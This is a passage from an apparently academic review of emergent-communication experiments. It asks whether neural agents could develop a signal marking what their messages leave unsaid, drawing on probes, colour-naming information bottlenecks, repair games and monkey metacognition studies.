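These senders left out detail even though they had plenty of symbols for it. Dessí and colleagues measured only the messages, so their results do not show whether the features missing from the messages were still present in the sender.

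In the image game too, Bouchacourt and Baroni's figure of 0.33 shows that the agents rearranged the information, but it doesn't show what they lost. Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers, and a later layer multiplies the first by 100. The similarities between pictures change drastically, but no information is lost, since dividing by 100 restores the original. A network could also keep the broad pattern of similarities and blur every fine distinction. To find out what the agents lost, one has to try to recover the original information.

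The usual tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out what information it contains. Take the earlier example of 1,024 colours and 64 messages, with each message covering 16 colours. Let X be the colour, M the message and Z the activity of the layer from which the sender picks its symbols. The unsaid detail about the colour is then

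I(X;Z|M) = H(X|M) − H(X|Z,M),

which is the uncertainty left by the message minus the uncertainty left by the message and the internal state together. Nobody can calculate the last term directly for a large network. But suppose a probe receives Z and M and gives each colour a probability q. Its average loss, L = E[−log₂ q(X|Z,M)], can never be smaller than H(X|Z,M), and therefore

I(X;Z|M) ≥ H(X|M) − L.

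In the example, H(X|M) is 4 bits. A probe that can only guess among the 16 colours has a loss of 4 bits, so the bound is 0. If the probe's loss is 1 bit, at least 3 bits of unsaid detail remain in the sender. The loss must be measured on fresh examples, such as the same colours with different noise added, because a probe can memorise the examples it trained on.

The bound is one-sided because a probe that fails may be too crude to detect the information. Failure is therefore weaker evidence than success. Running the same probe before and after training would help, because untrained networks already preserve much of their input. If the probe succeeds before training and fails afterwards, training on the game has probably erased the detail, or at least made it harder to extract.

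It also matters which layer the experimenter probes. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that agents in this field usually receive images through a fixed, pre-trained vision network. Studies of such agents can relate the code to the input, but not to the agents' own perception of it. In Lazaridou's game, for instance, training could not alter VGG, so a probe of VGG would find plenty of detail however much the sender had discarded, and would reveal little more than a probe of the photograph. To show that the sender kept the detail, a probe has to find it in the layer that selects the symbol.

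Another, smaller worry is that human categories could reach the agents through the pre-trained network, VGG. The agents had learned nothing from human text, but VGG had learned from pictures that people had sorted and labelled. The labels are names of objects, though, and it is hard to see how the agents could get from them the idea that experience is indescribable.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, object to relying on probes alone for two reasons. Researchers have to choose what to probe for, which builds in their assumptions about what matters, and information found in a network may have no effect on what the network does. Wu and Xiao still use probes in their own experiment, on agents that signal their own states. The first objection matters little here, because the hypothesis specifies what to look for, which is the detail that the message omits.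 The second is serious, because the sender could hold three bits of colour information that make no difference to its choice of symbol. Showing that a sender signals unsaid detail therefore requires a successful probe, but it also requires changing the internal state and checking whether the symbol changes.

To keep the detail from disappearing, Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest forcing the agents' representations to stay closer to their input. Alternatively, the sender could have a second task that requires the detail. Either method would make an expressive limit more likely, where the sender's internal state is enough to identify the target but no available message conveys it. Without such a measure, a sender that seems unable to describe the target may instead have perceptual uncertainty, where its internal state is not enough to identify the target.

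### Measuring structure and influence

Even if the detail survives, observers still need a way to tell which symbol, if any, signals it. Researchers often start with topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, applied it to agents that received lists of attributes, such as "has a tail" or "is black", instead of photographs. For each pair of objects, the researchers counted the single-symbol changes needed to turn one message into the other and calculated how similar the two attribute lists were. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two quantities with its sign reversed, so a high score means that more similar objects have closer messages. The score was 0.13 with at most two symbols per message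 and 0.26 with at most ten. Agents that received raw pixels could also play the game, but they struggled to produce structured messages.

A limit signal, which tells the receiver that the message leaves out something in the sender's internal state, would probably not show up in this measure. Its use would depend on how much the rest of the message omits, so a sender could use it for two very different objects, or for only one of two similar objects. A code with such a signal could even score lower than one without it.

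Another kind of test asks whether the receiver makes any use of the messages. Dessí and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Ryan Lowe and others, on the difficulty of measuring emergent communication, for the point that performance drops when agents cannot communicate. Wu and Xiao make this drop part of their definition of a meaningful signal:

Δ = reward with messages − reward without messages,

which has to be well above zero. In a referential game where the receiver has no other clue to the target, any score above chance already shows that some messages matter. It does not show that every symbol does. A symbol could appear reliably whenever the sender had lost a lot of detail and have no effect on the receiver at all, like a nervous habit that nobody notices. To rule this out, an experimenter would replace that one symbol while leaving the rest of the message alone, and see whether the receiver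 acts differently.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for the meanings of messages automatically. The method groups pictures by a known property, such as having a circle on the left, then looks for positions in the message where the symbol is the same throughout the group. It treats several such positions as a combination, and it discards any position that is also constant across all other groups, since a symbol that never changes cannot distinguish anything. It then lists the patterns it found, each with the properties shared by all pictures whose messages contain it. Vanderplaetse and colleagues tested the method on drawings of two shapes in different arrangements and on cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects, and report that it found relevant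 patterns.

As it stands, the method would probably miss a limit signal, because it can only link symbols to properties on the experimenter's list, all of which are properties of the picture. In the test with drawings, the researchers also dropped as an outlier any message that made up less than 15 per cent of a sender's messages for a given arrangement. That step could remove a signal that the sender used only in unusually difficult cases. Both problems look fixable by keeping the rare messages and adding a property such as "a probe finds more than two bits of unsaid detail here", so that the algorithm could search for symbols that go with it.

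### Translators that have read human text

Levy and colleagues translated their agents' messages into English without a dictionary. They took a language model pretrained on English and trained it further on two separate collections, one of agents' messages and one of captions that people had written for photographs, with no message paired with its caption. The model learned partly by back-translation, in which it translates a text into the other language and back, then adjusts to recover the original.

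They scored the translations with BLEU, which here counts the word sequences a translation shares with human captions for the picture. The best code scored 9.2 and the worst 6.1. Messages from agents that had not learned the game scored 0.07, so the translator was not just producing plausible captions that happened to match. The same method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, though it had far fewer to learn from. The translations usually caught the main object or theme but not the fine detail. On a measure of how well a text fits a picture, the translations scored 0.19, against 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for the untrained agents. Translation quality on the same pictures was uncorrelated between codes from different training runs, which suggests that each pair of agents had invented its own code.

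The translator sometimes added things that were not in the picture. One translation was accurate except for its last words, "and a mouse". Levy and colleagues attribute this to the training captions, which were all of similar length, so the system learned to keep writing after it had run out of content.

A translator trained on captions would almost certainly not find talk of ineffability in a code that has none, because captions don't contain statements that words fail. For the same reason, it would miss a real limit signal. A translator trained on novels, diaries and philosophy could wrongly find such talk. No message is paired with a particular English sentence, so the system looks for a mapping that makes the translations resemble its English texts and lets it recover the original messages. If some of those texts describe a feeling as beyond words, training would favor translating some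 messages that way, and rare or irregular messages would be likely candidates. I don't know how often this would happen, but "and a mouse" shows that content in a translation can come from the English texts alone.

Human readers are similarly generous in interpreting the symbols. In one of the 2016 experiments, Lazaridou and her co-authors taught the sender the names of 100 ordinary objects while it played the game, then showed people its symbols as words. Across all the pairs tested, people chose the right picture 68 per cent of the time. When the sender used "dolphin" for a picture of a stretch of sea, all ten participants chose correctly, partly because they could connect dolphins with the sea, regardless of what had produced the symbol in the network.

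Wu and Xiao exclude language models as players but see no problem with using one afterwards to interpret the code from examples of messages paired with what was happening at the time. The interpreter takes no part in the game, so any structure in the code must still come from the demands of the task.

Wu and Xiao are right that an interpreter cannot contaminate the agents, but their argument does not address the risk that it will describe them wrongly. If a language model reports that symbol 41 means "I cannot put this into words", the report may draw heavily on human text, even though none of the symbol's true meaning comes from it. Pairing messages with situations does limit the interpreter's freedom more than Levy's method does. Wu and Xiao also call their interpretation strategies tentative, and in their own small experiment they use probes and interventions rather than a language model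 as interpreter.

Researchers should treat a translation as a hypothesis. They should also run the same translator on a control code from agents whose messages can convey everything the sender contains. If ineffability appears in that translation too, the idea comes from the translator. Levy and colleagues suggest translating messages into English and back, then using the receiver's performance to measure how much has survived. An experimenter could adapt this by deleting the phrase about words failing before translating back. If the receiver does equally well with the new message, the phrase probably corresponded to nothing that mattered in the game. If symbol 41 is a limit signal, the probe should also predict when the sender will use it on new pictures.

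## Colour games: how much detail agents put into words

In the image games, researchers could rarely say what a symbol meant, so they could not calculate how much it left out. This is easier with colour, which is the standard example of an indescribable quality but can be specified by three numbers. In a coordinate system called CIELAB, the distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Researchers can therefore measure in bits how much a colour word conveys, and compare the words that agents invent with those of human languages.

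### The information bottleneck

Having more colour words lets speakers distinguish shades more precisely but makes the vocabulary more unwieldy, so every set of colour words is a compromise. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, argue that human languages come close to the best possible compromise. They measure this with the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing a signal while keeping the information that matters for some purpose.

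In their model, a speaker who looks at a colour is not certain exactly which colour it is. She has a belief B, which spreads probability over the colour and others that look like it. She chooses a word W, and the listener uses it to form his own belief about the colour, U. The best code is the one that minimises

F = I(B;W) − β I(W;U).

The first term is the code's complexity, the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's belief. The second term contains the code's accuracy, the number of bits the word carries about the colour. The weight β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy offsets.

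Suppose eight equally common shades form a circle. When the speaker sees one, she gives it a probability of one half and each of its two neighbours a quarter. Identifying a shade takes 3 bits, but her belief leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so even a perfect description of that belief would convey only 1.5 bits about the colour. A coarse code might have four words, each covering two neighbouring shades, and a fine code eight, one per shade.

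| Code | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F when β = 2 | F when β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −2.75 |
| Eight words | 3 | 1.50 | 0 | −3 |

Lower values of F are better, so the coarse code is better when β is 2 and the fine code is better when β is 4. The fine code carries one more bit about the speaker's belief but only 0.31 more bits about the colour, because her beliefs about neighbouring shades overlap. A shorter paper by the same team, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), describes the extremes. A single word is enough if β is 1 or less, and every colour gets its own word as β grows without limit.

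Ineffability, as Ji and colleagues define it, rises as complexity falls, because each bit of complexity that a code saves is a bit of the speaker's state left unsaid. In the example, the coarse code leaves 1 bit of the speaker's belief unsaid, but only 0.31 bits of that would have helped the listener work out the colour.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the account on the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and on similar data from English. All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, with β only slightly above 1. To make sure the test was not too easy, they shifted each language's categories round the circle of hues to create 39 imaginary variants. The real language achieved a better trade-off than all its variants in 93 per cent of cases.

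The best codes turn out to have soft edges. For a belief b, the ideal speaker uses word w with probability proportional to

q(w) exp(−β D(b, w)),

where q(w) is how often she uses the word overall. D(b, w) is the loss, a measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how far the listener's belief would be from hers after hearing w. For a shade between green and blue, two words may lose about the same amount, so she will sometimes use one and sometimes the other. People also name some regions of colour inconsistently.

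### Networks that name 330 colours

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same 330 chips to see whether efficient codes would emerge without any reward for efficiency. The sender received a chip's three coordinates and sent one word from a vocabulary of 1,024, more than three per chip. The receiver got the word and two chips, and had to pick the one the sender had been given.

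The researchers also varied how similar the two chips could be. In the hardest setting the agents could learn, the chips had to be further apart than the closest 20 per cent of all pairs, rising to the closest 80 per cent in the easiest setting.

In 60 successful runs across these settings, the agents' codes came about as close to the theoretical limit as human languages do, and they fell in the same narrow range along it, with β between 1 and 1.14. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits. Identifying one of 330 chips takes about 8.4 bits, so even the most detailed code left out more than 5.5 bits about which chip the sender had received, although the vocabulary could carry 10 bits.

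A more detailed code would have slightly increased the agents' reward. Chaabouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to build codes with which ideal players would always find the target. In the hardest setting, the simplest such code had a complexity of 5.39 bits, while the most successful agents used 2.50 bits and found the target 95.45 per cent of the time. In the easiest setting, the simplest such code had a complexity of 3.12 bits, while the agents used 2.24 bits and succeeded 98.78 per cent of the time.

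Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the discrete channel was responsible, so they trained some agents with REINFORCE, which uses single symbols throughout, and others with Gumbel-softmax at several temperatures. All the agents sent single symbols in testing, so the channel's continuity varied only during training.

Agents trained with single symbols developed the simplest codes. Smoother training channels led to more complex codes, and at the highest temperature the codes were also clearly less efficient. Giving the sender a larger network did not make its code more detailed. With a discrete channel, larger senders developed simpler codes, so it is unlikely that the networks were too small to handle more words.

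Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, also obtained colour codes with a near-optimal trade-off. In their game, according to Chaabouni and colleagues, the receiver had to reconstruct the colour from the message alone.

Two codes can have the same complexity and accuracy but divide up the colours differently. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) showed that many highly efficient codes are not much like human ones. Networks moved towards human systems more clearly when they both communicated and passed the code on to new learners than when they did only one of these. Agents that use an efficient code may therefore not draw the distinctions a person would.

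### Messages that carry little more than the task requires

Colour games make it hard to find out why agents leave information out, because nobody can say exactly how much the games require. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, designed two games in which the minimum required is known.

In the first game, the sender received a random number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, and sent one of 1,024 symbols. The receiver had to output the full number but already knew some of the digits. If it knew five of them, the sender needed to convey only 3 bits. The sender could have sent all 8 bits in every version, and the receiver would have done just as well. In the second game, the sender got an image of two handwritten digits, and the receiver had to say which class the pair belonged to. The researchers divided the hundred possible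 pairs into between 2 and 100 equal classes. With ten classes, the sender needed to convey at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while the channel could carry 10 bits.

In both games, the messages carried close to the minimum information the receiver needed. The amount rose when the receiver needed more, even though the sender's input was the same. If a sender's messages carried too much information at the start of training, the amount fell towards the minimum, and if they carried too little, it rose. The amount stayed near the minimum even with training methods that included a term rewarding varied messages.

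The one exception was when the receiver already knew all eight digits. The messages should then have carried no information, but they still carried a considerable amount. When Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages so that they no longer matched the numbers, the receiver did just as well. It had been ignoring the messages, so they communicated nothing even though they varied with the sender's input.

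The finding also helps explain the image games. Naming one of about 500 categories takes roughly 9 bits, while comparing a feature such as the average brightness of two pictures takes only a few. Agents that only have to make such comparisons have little reason to develop words for cats and dogs.

In the hundreds of codes that Boldt and Mortensen generated, entropy and success were correlated at 0.57, but many codes were not on the frontier of high accuracy and low entropy. They do not regard the tendency as strict minimisation of entropy, and call for more investigation.

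### Too few messages or too little reward

A message may omit something in the sender's state because the channel is too narrow, as in the earlier example with 1,024 colours and 64 messages, or because the task does not reward saying more. Only the first is an expressive limit. If someone calls Dennett's milk "white" because her friend only asked whether it was milk or orange juice, she leaves out a great deal, but not because language limits her.

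An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing the channel and the task separately.

| Change | Channel is full | Task does not reward the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Add symbols and keep the task | Messages can carry more | Messages change little |
| Make the task harder and keep the channel | Messages carry no more, and success falls | Messages carry more |

By this test, the omissions in Kharitonov's games were mostly due to the task. Increasing the number game's vocabulary from 256 symbols to 1,024 or 4,096 made little difference to how informative the messages were, whereas hiding more digits from the receiver made them more informative.

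Chaabouni's agents had enough words for every chip, and a more detailed code would have raised their reward a little, so neither description fits them as neatly. The remaining obstacle seems to have been learning such a code. A new distinction is useful only once the sender makes it and the receiver responds to it, which is hard to coordinate over a discrete channel.

Another of Kharitonov's experiments supports this. The researchers gave the digit images random labels, so the agents could succeed in training only by memorising them. Networks joined by a continuous link learned the labels almost perfectly within 150 rounds of training, while agents trained with a nearly discrete channel were still well below 20 per cent accuracy after 200. An extra layer also helped these agents more before the channel than after it, which suggests that they had trouble transmitting the information.

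The sender had hundreds of unused words, so this is not strictly an expressive limit. But after training, those words are useless to a receiver that never learned them, just as a person's new name for turquoise34 would mean nothing to anyone else. A deliberately narrow channel is safer for an experiment on limit signals, because the researcher can then prove that no code would have conveyed everything.

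### Rewarding detail and charging for it

In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025), agents earn a reward for conveying detail even when the game does not require it. The researchers separate utility, which is success at the task, from informativeness, which is how well the receiver can reconstruct what the sender perceived. Their example is a passenger who has only two words for telling a distracted driver the angle of the steering wheel. Words meaning "straight" and "veering" would be best for keeping the car on the road. Words that each covered half the circle would convey the angle most accurately, but would help less with driving straight.

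Their agents maximise

λ_U × utility − λ_I × distortion − λ_C × complexity,

where distortion is the gap between the sender's belief and the receiver's reconstruction of it, and each λ is a weight that the researchers choose. In the colour game, the sender received a colour with some random noise added. The receiver reconstructed it from the message and then chose between the target and one other colour. After the agents had learned the game, the researchers gradually raised the price of complexity. The codes became simpler, passing through the whole range found in human languages, and at the simple end they had only five signals.

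These codes were more like human ones than codes from agents trained only for success. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance from a human language to the nearest artificial code was 0.15, compared with 0.42 for ordinary agents that sent single symbols and 0.18 for the theoretically optimal codes.

In this design, the sender has a reason to convey more detail than the choice between two colours requires, so any detail it still omits is mainly due to the penalty for conveying it. A penalty differs from a limit because the sender can accept the penalty and convey more. *SANEmerg* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that manage communication networks, separates the two. It caps the size of a message and separately restricts how much information the message may contain about the sender's state. A filter ranks the parts of each message by their contribution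 to the task, and when bandwidth is short, the system sends the most useful parts first. A sender can therefore have a component that identifies the least useful parts and drops them, but here the engineers built that component in.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) also shows how few words agents need when nothing rewards detail. The agents, trained in groups of ten, took turns as sender and receiver and shared only symbols and feedback on each game. The paper points out that some earlier models, including those of Tucker and others (2022) and Gualdoni and others (2024), let agents share internal representations or the error signals that adjust their weights.

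Both agents saw the same three colours, and the sender referred to one of them with a single symbol out of 100. Agents that also learned to imitate each other's choices succeeded in 99.13 per cent of games, and about nine symbols made up 95 per cent of their messages. Without imitation, agents succeeded in 99.54 per cent of games and used about 20 symbols for the same share of messages. A broad word was usually enough because the sender could see the two colours it had to rule out.

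Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, used a similar game with three colours, but their agents first learned colour names from people, so the study cannot test whether an idea can arise without human language. It does show that senders can adjust their words to the difficulty of the situation, as they tended to choose words that covered a smaller range of colours when one of the other colours was close to the target.

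People can also deal with hard cases by saying more. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Monroe and others, in which speakers playing the same kind of game used longer and more descriptive phrases when the colours were similar. But the agents' training data included only games in which a person had used a single word, which excluded phrases like "sort of green".

### Whether any agent marked a colour as hard to name

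None of these colour experiments reports a symbol that agents reserved for colours they could not name well. But the researchers were asking other questions and could easily have overlooked one.

The nearest thing to a limit signal in these games is inconsistent naming. To find out how Chaabouni's senders named a chip, the researchers drew 25 words from each sender's probabilities. A sender without a settled name for the chip might produce several different words. An observer can read this variation as hesitation, but the receiver got only one word per game and could not detect it. The same problem arises in Zaslavsky's model. The ideal speaker's choice of word depends on the loss D(b, w), the sort of quantity a limit signal would have to track, but the listener hears "green" whether the loss is large or small.

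When each message is a single symbol, a limit signal is also hard to tell from a colour name. If a sender had a symbol for shades between green and blue, an observer would reasonably translate it as "teal". A general symbol for colours that are hard to name would cover scattered patches along the borders of many categories. Its category would be far from convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its colours would often pass through colours with other names.

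Zhang and colleagues did find highly non-convex categories, but even frequent words had them, and the categories became more convex when the sender had to communicate with many receivers. Their suggestion that pairs of agents develop private conventions fits these results better than a shared signal for difficulty does. One could test whether a symbol signals difficulty by training several pairs whose categories have different borders. A symbol that does should move with the borders instead of staying on one colour, such as teal.

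The agents also had little opportunity to learn the difference between failing to perceive a colour and failing to convey it. Chaabouni's senders received exact coordinates, and the researchers used the information bottleneck's uncertain belief only to calculate complexity and accuracy. Tucker's senders received noisy colours, but the noise was equally strong for all of them. Nobody reports probing the senders in either experiment to measure how much colour information remained in the layer that chose the word.

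The main obstacle was that a limit signal would not have increased the agents' reward. The receiver always had to choose a colour immediately, and its best choice was the colour the message made most likely. Learning that the word fit poorly would not by itself have changed that choice. Rare signals may also be hard to establish in general. Boldt and Mortensen found that even their best codes lack the long tail of rare words that human languages have. Most symbols in use were about equally common, and the rest almost never appeared.

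In Toquebiau's design, one can work out exactly what such a signal would have gained. For each symbol w, the sender calculates a score,

δ(w) = s(target, w) − ln Σ exp s(other, w),

where s measures how well a symbol fits a colour and the sum runs over the other colours in the scene. It then converts the scores into probabilities by a rule (softmax) that takes account only of the differences between them. If three symbols score 3, 1 and 0, the sender will choose the first about 84 per cent of the time, at a temperature of 1. If they score −1, −3 and −4, it will do exactly the same, although every one of these symbols now fits some other colour better than the target. The sender has calculated that all its words are bad, and this makes no difference to what it sends.

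The design does allow an exception. A symbol that fitted all three colours equally well would always score −ln 2, or about −0.69, which is higher than −1, so the sender would tend to choose it when every other word scored worse. It would mean something like "none of my words picks this out". But the receiver would have to guess among three colours, so the symbol would help only when all the other words did worse than guessing, which can rarely happen to agents that succeed 99 per cent of the time. It would be more useful if the receiver could do something other than guess, such as ask for another message.

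## Games in which agents can stay silent, ask again or decline to answer

In most referential games, the receiver can't ask for another message. *ReferentialGym* (2020), a framework for building and classifying these games, calls the basic version "0-rounded", meaning that the receiver sends nothing back and must choose after one message, however unclear. Sending a message also usually carries no penalty, an assumption that *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) writes as c(a) = 0, where c(a) is the cost of action a. As in the colour games, a sender under these rules gains almost nothing by indicating that its message is incomplete.

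Some researchers have changed the rules so that agents can ask for more, are penalized for what they say, or can refuse to choose. The resulting signals resemble a limit signal, but most of them track noise in the channel or the receiver's confusion rather than detail that the sender has but cannot express.

### Asking again over a noisy line

Linguists call the ways speakers detect and clear up misunderstandings, such as asking "the blue one?", "conversational repair". Lemon (2022), in *Conversational Grounding in Emergent Communication*, called for research on agents that could resolve disagreements and errors in this way. Nikolaus (2024), in *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair*, tested a game in which the receiver could send messages back to the sender.

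The sender received one of 256 objects, defined by four attributes with four possible values each, and sent ten symbols from an alphabet of two. This allows 1,024 messages, or four per object. The receiver had to pick the target out of two objects. Each of the sender's symbols had a fixed probability, between 0 and 0.9, of being replaced by a blank that the receiver could recognise. After each symbol the receiver sent back one of two feedback symbols, which the sender took into account when choosing its next symbol. Other pairs played the same game without feedback.

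Without noise, pairs with and without feedback were both almost perfect. At every other noise level the pairs with feedback did better, and their lead was largest when the probability of noise was 0.7. The lead shrank at 0.9, where training also became less stable. Part of the reason it shrank must be that noise at this level erases all ten symbols in 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of games. The receiver then has to guess, so no pair could score above about 83 per cent.

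Nikolaus found that, at a noise level of 0.5, the feedback symbols were correlated with the symbols the receiver had just heard, so they may have worked partly as acknowledgements. They were also correlated with the attributes of the two objects in front of the receiver. This information would have been useful to the sender, which could not see the second object. If the two objects differ only in shape and the receiver can convey this, the sender need only describe the shape. The feedback was uncorrelated with whether noise had struck the previous symbol, which suggests that it did not mean "I missed that".

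In a further test, an extra term in training pushed the receivers to report noise, and they then conveyed almost nothing else. These pairs still did better than pairs without feedback, but worse than pairs whose receivers had developed their own use for feedback. A limit signal could face the same competition for space, because a symbol that means "my words fall short" leaves less room for details about the target.

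Some receivers gave feedback about noise in the channel, and the others gave feedback about what they had heard and could see. Neither kind was about the sender's state. Nikolaus also ran versions with 10,000 or more possible objects, too many for 1,024 messages to identify individually. But the sender still had to convey only enough to tell two objects apart, and the analysis of the feedback comes from the 256-object game.

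The length of a conversation can also be a sign that the receiver is confused. In *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2017), the agents exchanged messages for as many rounds as they needed. They talked longer when the receiver was less confident of its answer.

### Building in redundancy

A sender can also guard against misunderstanding in advance. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained senders to describe photographs with ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, while noise masked some of the symbols before they reached the receiver. The receiver picked the target from up to 1,024 photographs during training and up to 4,096 in testing. It could not reply. The sender never found out whether noise had masked any symbols, and both agents were told only whether the choice was right.

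The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, of agents trained with 1,024 candidates. Where there was noise, it masked each symbol with a probability of one half.

| Training | Candidates in the test | Test without noise | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 1,024 | 99 | 11 |
| Without noise | 4,096 | 97 | 6 |
| With noise | 1,024 | 99 | 82 |
| With noise | 4,096 | 97 | 68 |

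The agents trained with noise learned to spread the information over the whole message. With 4,096 candidates, they did about as well with five symbols masked as the other agents did with one masked.

Repeating a message to repair errors works only if the channel has spare capacity. Ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20 allow about 10 trillion messages, and even five allow 3.2 million, which is more than enough to give each of roughly a million photographs its own message. A channel narrow enough to limit what the agents can express would have no capacity left for repetition, so this kind of repair would be of little use.

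The sender makes every message redundant because noise was common in training. Redundancy therefore doesn't indicate that anything has gone wrong, and no symbol tells the receiver that a particular message is unreliable.

The researchers then added random numbers to the picture features that both agents received, which comes closer to perceptual uncertainty. Success fell to about 70 per cent with 1,024 candidates and 50 per cent with 4,096, even when the channel was clear. Agents trained on a noisy channel did no better than the others, so what they had learned about channel noise did not carry over to noise in the pictures.

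The sender does have something like a measure of confidence. Whenever it chooses a symbol, a second output of the same network predicts the reward. Training compares the actual reward with this prediction, which makes learning steadier, but the receiver never gets the prediction. If it did, the sender would in effect be marking its messages as more or less reliable, which the senders in the other games above do not do either. Even then, the prediction would not be a limit signal, because a low value could mean that the picture was blurred, that it resembled many others or that the code had no good description for it.

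### What silence means when speaking costs something

Penalizing messages gives agents a reason to say less. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports on models that described pictures to people in 20-round games. Models trained for success alone were more accurate, but their messages were much longer and did not get more efficient as the game went on. People responded faster to models that had also been penalized for their messages. These models had learned from human language, so the experiment can show the effect of a penalty but not where an idea comes from.

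If the sender may also stay silent, and a correct choice earns 1, it should speak only when

P(success | message) − P(success | silence) > c,

where c is the cost of the message. Suppose the target is a dog in nine games out of ten. The cheapest code is to say nothing about dogs and to name everything else, and a receiver that hears nothing will learn to pick the dog. Silence is then simply the word for "dog".

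Suppose the receiver must name the exact colour in the earlier example of 1,024 equally common colours and 64 messages. It can make only one guess for each message and one for silence, so it can be right about at most 65 colours. If messages are free, the sender can divide the remaining colours among its signals in any way without affecting accuracy. If each message has a cost between 0 and 1, the best code uses each message for a single colour and silence for the other 960.

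In this code, the sender stays silent for colours that have no word of their own. The sender's state identifies the colour but no message does, so this is a true expressive limit. But a sender that had seen the colour too poorly to name it would also do best to stay silent, because its message would probably be wrong and would still carry a penalty. The receiver can't tell these cases apart, because silence means only "none of the 64" to it. The same ambiguity is a concern in Wu and Xiao's 2026 experiment, where agents can also stay silent.

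The listener can instead bear the penalty for communicating. In *Over-communicate no more* (2022), it has to reach a target and can give up a move to request a message. The request reflects what the listener needs to know, not the speaker's state.

In *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023), a listener that is not sure enough of what the speaker meant can refuse to choose. The speaker earns 1 for a correct choice and loses 1 for a wrong one, while a refusal costs it a smaller amount, w. Suppose both agents shared these payoffs and the listener's best guess had a probability p of being right. Choosing would earn 2p − 1 on average, so refusing would be better if

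p < (1 − w)/2.

With w = 0.2, the listener should refuse when p is below 0.4. With only two pictures, the better guess is right at least half the time, so the listener should never refuse. A game meant to produce refusals therefore needs more candidates or a heavier penalty for wrong choices. The speaker in this work produces English rather than an emergent code, and the refusal again reflects the listener's confusion.

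### Monkeys that could decline a memory test

Psychologists who study animals have faced a similar problem for decades. An animal cannot say "I don't remember", so researchers give it a response that might mean this. They disagree about whether it does.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two monkeys on whether they could pick out an image they had seen earlier from among others. On two-thirds of trials, a monkey could decline the test and receive a less preferred food, and on the rest it had to take the test. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys' accuracy fell with longer delays, and they declined tests after long delays. But when they could decline, they remained accurate on the long-delay tests they took.

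The forced trials provide a baseline. A monkey that remembers the image on 60 per cent of trials and otherwise guesses among four will get 70 per cent of forced tests right. If it declines tests at random, it will also get 70 per cent of the tests it chooses to take right, but if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will get all of them right. Higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones therefore indicates that the monkey's choice depends on something related to its memory.

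Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, used the same logic with a harder task. Six monkeys saw five images in a row, drawn from a set of 6,000. They then saw two of the five and had to touch the one that had appeared earlier. A correct answer earned two food pellets, an error earned none and led to a time-out, and declining earned one pellet. A monkey that was guessing would average one pellet whether it answered or declined, so the time-out made declining the better option.

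The monkeys made more mistakes when the two images had been close together in the list, and they declined more of these tests. They were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. Nothing in the images showed how far apart they had been in the list, so the appearance of difficult tests can't easily explain the result.

### Whether declining requires any monitoring

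A serious problem in many studies is that an animal can recognise difficult trials by how they look. Suppose it has to judge whether a box of dots is sparse or dense and can press a third button to skip the trial. It makes errors and gets time-outs on boxes of medium density, so it may learn to press the third button whenever it sees one. The button would then mean "medium", much as a symbol used for colours between green and blue might mean "teal", and the animal would not need to monitor its own uncertainty.

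A version of this objection applies to memory tests, because a monkey could learn to decline after a long wait. That would explain why Hampton's monkeys declined more tests after long delays, but not why, after equally long delays, they did better on tests they accepted than on tests they were forced to take.

An animal could also use its own behaviour as a cue, hesitating when it has forgotten and declining whenever it notices the hesitation. Templer and colleagues call such cues public because an observer could use them too, whereas real monitoring would draw on information that only the animal has. Their monkeys took about 1.57 seconds to decline a test and 1.37 seconds to accept one. But the rate of declining varied with the distance between the images in the list and response times did not, so hesitation could not account for the pattern.

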